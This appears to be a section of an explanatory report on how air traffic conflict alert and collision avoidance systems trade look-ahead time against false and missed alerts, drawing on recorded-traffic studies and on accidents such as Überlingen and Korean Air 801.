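A conflict alert warns air traffic controllers that two aircraft are about to come too close. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) describes the basic steps. The system projects each aircraft's position from its present speed and heading, up to the look-ahead time. It then compares the projected distances between the aircraft with the required separation, which at cruising altitude is usually 5 nautical miles (about 9 kilometres) horizontally or 1,000 feet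 vertically. If the aircraft would break both limits at the same moment, the system raises an alert.

The look-ahead time has to be long enough for the controller to notice the alert, choose an instruction and radio it, and for the pilot and aircraft to respond. A longer time means fewer late warnings but more premature ones. Suppose two aircraft are flying toward the same point, and one will turn away in 12 seconds as planned. A system without the flight plan raises an alert, even though the planned turn will resolve the conflict.

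Controllers and pilots use systems with very different look-ahead times:

| System | Who gets the warning | Look-ahead time | How it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS | Pilots | 20–48 seconds for a traffic warning, 15–35 seconds for an instruction | Straight lines, then a few standard climbs or descents |
| ACAS X, designed to succeed TCAS | Pilots | 40 seconds in simplified examples | Many possible paths, weighted by probability |
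| Conflict Alert | Controllers | About 2–3 minutes | Present speed and heading |
| Conflict Probe | Controllers | Up to 20 minutes | Speed, heading and flight plans |

The TCAS times come from a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) presentation. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012) describes the two systems for controllers. Conflict Probe's longer look-ahead lets controllers plan around a problem instead of reacting to it.

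### How a small error grows

A small error in an aircraft's measured speed or direction becomes a large error in its predicted position. The table shows three errors projected 2 and 20 minutes ahead, for an aircraft flying at 450 knots (nautical miles per hour):

| Error in the measurement | Position error after 2 minutes | Position error after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, 20 knots | 0.67 nautical miles | 6.7 nautical miles |
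| Heading, 1 degree | 0.26 nautical miles | 2.6 nautical miles |
| Climb rate, 200 feet per minute | 400 feet | 4,000 feet |

After 2 minutes, all three errors are well below the required separation. After 20 minutes, the speed error alone exceeds the horizontal limit, and the climb-rate error is four times the vertical limit.

Suppose that speed errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20 knots, and that they change the predicted passing distance by the full amount in the table. If two aircraft at the same altitude are going to pass 8 nautical miles apart, the system would raise a false alarm about 3 times in a million when they are 2 minutes away, but 30 percent of the time at 20 minutes. If they are on an exact collision course instead, it would almost never miss the conflict at 2 minutes but would miss it 45 percent of the time at 20.

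### Errors measured on recorded flights

Real aircraft also turn, climb and descend, which a straight-line projection cannot predict. The effect is large in a NASA study by Guerreiro, Butler and colleagues, *Conflict Detection Performance Analysis for Function Allocation Using Time-Shifted Recorded Traffic Data*. They took a day of US flights from March 2013 and randomly shifted the starting times by up to an hour. Controllers had kept the real aircraft apart, so the shift was necessary to create conflicts, and it produced 15,574 of them. The researchers then ran a straight-line conflict detector once per simulated minute, without adding any measurement errors:

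| Look-ahead time | Alerts that were false | Conflicts missed at a given check | Conflicts never detected | Average warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 14.7% | 13.9% | 13.9% | 30 seconds |
| 2 minutes | 25.6% | 24.6% | 8.4% | 70 seconds |
| 5 minutes | 47.9% | 45.7% | 6.9% | 149 seconds |
| 10 minutes | 64.0% | 61.7% | 6.5% | 218 seconds |
| 20 minutes | 74.4% | 73.4% | 6.3% | 287 seconds |

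The third column overstates the danger of long look-ahead times. If the detector misses a conflict 15 minutes ahead but finds it 5 minutes ahead, the early failures count as missed alerts even though the controller still gets a warning. The share of conflicts never detected is a better measure of false-safe errors, and it fell as the look-ahead time increased.

Most of that improvement came in the first few minutes. Extending the look-ahead time from 2 to 20 minutes caught another 328 conflicts but added about 176,000 false alerts, or 537 for each extra conflict. These figures count the same alert again at every check, so a controller would get fewer separate false alarms.

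Checking more often reduced missed conflicts much more than looking further ahead did. With a 20-minute look-ahead time, the detector missed 45 percent of conflicts entirely when it checked every five minutes, 6.3 percent when it checked every minute, and 0.4 percent when it checked every 15 seconds. Frequent searching also helped in the path-finding experiments.

Guerreiro and colleagues then added measurement errors of the same sizes as in the worked example, one kind at a time. With a 20-minute look-ahead, the heading error raised the share of false alerts from 74.4 to 74.9 percent, the speed error raised it to 78.6 percent, and the climb-rate error raised it to 88.3 percent. Since nearly three quarters of the alerts were false even without these errors, changes of course or altitude were probably the main cause of false alerts.

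*Performance Analysis of a Conflict Probe Utilizing Only State Vector Information*, an earlier study by Bilimoria, Paglione and Lee, attributes more of the long-range error to measurement. The researchers used almost eight hours of traffic around Indianapolis. Missed and false alert rates rose steeply up to 5 minutes ahead, then slowly toward 100 percent. When the researchers excluded missed and false alerts that a planned change of route or altitude could explain, the rates fell substantially at short look-ahead times but less at long ones. They concluded that growing errors in the radar tracks became more important at longer look-ahead times. But they could not account for every change of route or speed, because flight plans often omit shortcuts and generally omit speed changes. They also had only 70 conflicts that a detector could have predicted 20 minutes ahead.

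The useful look-ahead time also depends on how researchers score the alerts and on the phase of flight. *Aircraft conflict detection methods*, a study from Delft University of Technology, tested straight-line detection on real traffic data. With lenient scoring, looking more than 120 seconds ahead brought no benefit overall, but for cruising aircraft the limit was 300 seconds. With strict scoring, no look-ahead time was effective overall, but look-ahead times of up to 180 seconds were effective in cruise.

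Flight plans make longer predictions possible, but Conflict Probe still raises many false alarms. In one set of Chicago traffic that Rein and colleagues analysed, the probe detected 94 percent of conflicts. It raised an alarm for only 12.6 percent of the other encounters, in which two aircraft came fairly near each other but kept the required separation. Yet only 12 percent of its alerts were correct, because fewer than 2 percent of the encounters were conflicts. In Washington traffic, software improvements cut the number of false alarms per correct alert from nine to four.

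### Projecting one path or choosing among many

These results show a drawback of predicting further ahead, but they do not test the problem that Beal and Nau found in game trees. A conflict alert system projects one path for each aircraft and issues an alert unless the whole projection looks safe. With the same data, a longer projection can therefore only add alerts. Looking further ahead increases false alarms in these systems, whereas it increased false-safe errors in the doomed-action example, where one safe-looking future was enough to approve an action.

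TCAS also chooses an escape. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains that TCAS first projects both aircraft in straight lines. If they would soon pass too close together, it simulates a standard climb and a standard descent, each starting after a 5-second delay for the pilot to react. It picks the direction that gives more separation, then the gentlest climb or descent rate that gives enough. It compares only a few paths, all less than a minute long.

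Even a single predicted response can be wrong. In 2002, two aircraft with TCAS collided over Überlingen in Germany. One pilot descended on a controller's instructions despite a TCAS advisory to climb, while the other crew descended as TCAS advised. Reversing the second crew's advisory could have prevented the collision, but the software did not do so.

ACAS X comes closest to tree search. Its designers use dynamic programming, which works backwards in time from the moment of a possible collision. For each situation one step earlier, the program evaluates every available action, such as climbing, descending or giving no instruction. It averages the penalties for what might follow, weighted by probability, and keeps the action with the lowest average. Repeating this produces a table of the best action in each situation, which the system checks once per second. The calculation covers more possible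 paths than there are particles in the universe, but takes about 10 minutes on a desktop computer.

This search continues until the aircraft collide or pass safely, so it does not need to guess how safe an unfinished path is, which is the main source of error in the doomed-action example. It also averages over the aircraft's possible movements instead of assuming the most favourable one. It can still make mistakes if its probabilities are wrong.

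In simulations, ACAS X reduced the risk of collision by nearly half compared with TCAS. It also gave 56 percent fewer alerts when aircraft were deliberately passing 500 feet apart vertically. One reason is that it sometimes waits when two aircraft are at almost the same altitude, until it becomes clearer which will be higher. But it gave more alerts than TCAS during approaches to parallel runways (10,363 compared with 7,580), a situation its designers had not included in the model.

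### Alerts that people ignore or switch off

A false alarm in a shield can cause harm by triggering an unsafe fallback. In air traffic control, false alarms can also affect how people respond to the next warning. Allendoerfer and colleagues examined 607 conflict alerts and 178 minimum safe altitude warnings, which tell a controller that an aircraft is about to fly too low over terrain or obstacles. They estimated that 81 to 87 percent of the conflict alerts and 87 to 97 percent of the altitude warnings were unnecessary or a nuisance. Many were correct under the system's rules, but the controller was already dealing with the problem or did not need to act.

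In the study, controllers at centres that handle aircraft en route did not respond to 62 percent of conflict alerts. None of the unanswered alerts led to an operational error, such as a loss of the required separation, so the controllers seem to have been right to ignore them. But controllers may get used to ignoring alerts and then miss a real one. They may also try to silence the alerts. Allendoerfer and colleagues describe an accident investigation which found that someone had muted the loudspeaker for altitude warnings with paper and masking tape.

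Nuisance alerts can also make controllers' work harder. Diack, Blundell and Li (2024), in *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness*, reviewed short-term conflict alerts and classified 313, nearly all of the sample, as false. Causes included poorly aligned position data from different sensors, a problem that a shorter look-ahead time would not necessarily fix. Of the 26 controllers they surveyed, 73 percent reported a higher workload and 38 percent said they were less aware of the traffic situation.

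A controller may also fail to act on a correct warning for other reasons. In January 2025, a passenger jet and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport. AeroXplorer's *100% Preventable* reports that a conflict warning had appeared when the two aircraft were 1.6 miles apart, but the controller issued no safety alert. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB (2026), notes that this controller was handling both the airport's local traffic and its helicopters. AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report* explains that the jet's TCAS worked as designed but gave no instruction to climb or descend because of its altitude limits. The NTSB has since recommended that the FAA require ACAS X on new aircraft and require existing aircraft that must carry TCAS to replace it with ACAS X.

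The clearest case of a disabled warning is Korean Air flight 801, which crashed into a hill while approaching Guam in August 1997, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. The FAA had deliberately inhibited the airport's minimum safe altitude warning system, and its accident summary, *Boeing 747-300*, gives the reason as "reliability concerns".

The NTSB attributed the crash mainly to the captain's poor briefing and execution of the approach, and to the other crew members' failure to monitor it properly. It listed the inhibited warning system as a contributing factor, along with the captain's fatigue and inadequate training. The investigators also criticised the FAA's quality assurance for the system in their findings, which the FAA reproduces in *KAL801 Findings* (2022). With a working system, the tower could have warned the crew, who could then have acted to avoid the hill.

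The Guam case concerns nuisance alerts rather than search depth, and nothing in the findings suggests that the system's look-ahead time was too long. A longer look-ahead time could contribute to a similar accident only indirectly, by producing so many false alarms that someone switched the warning off.
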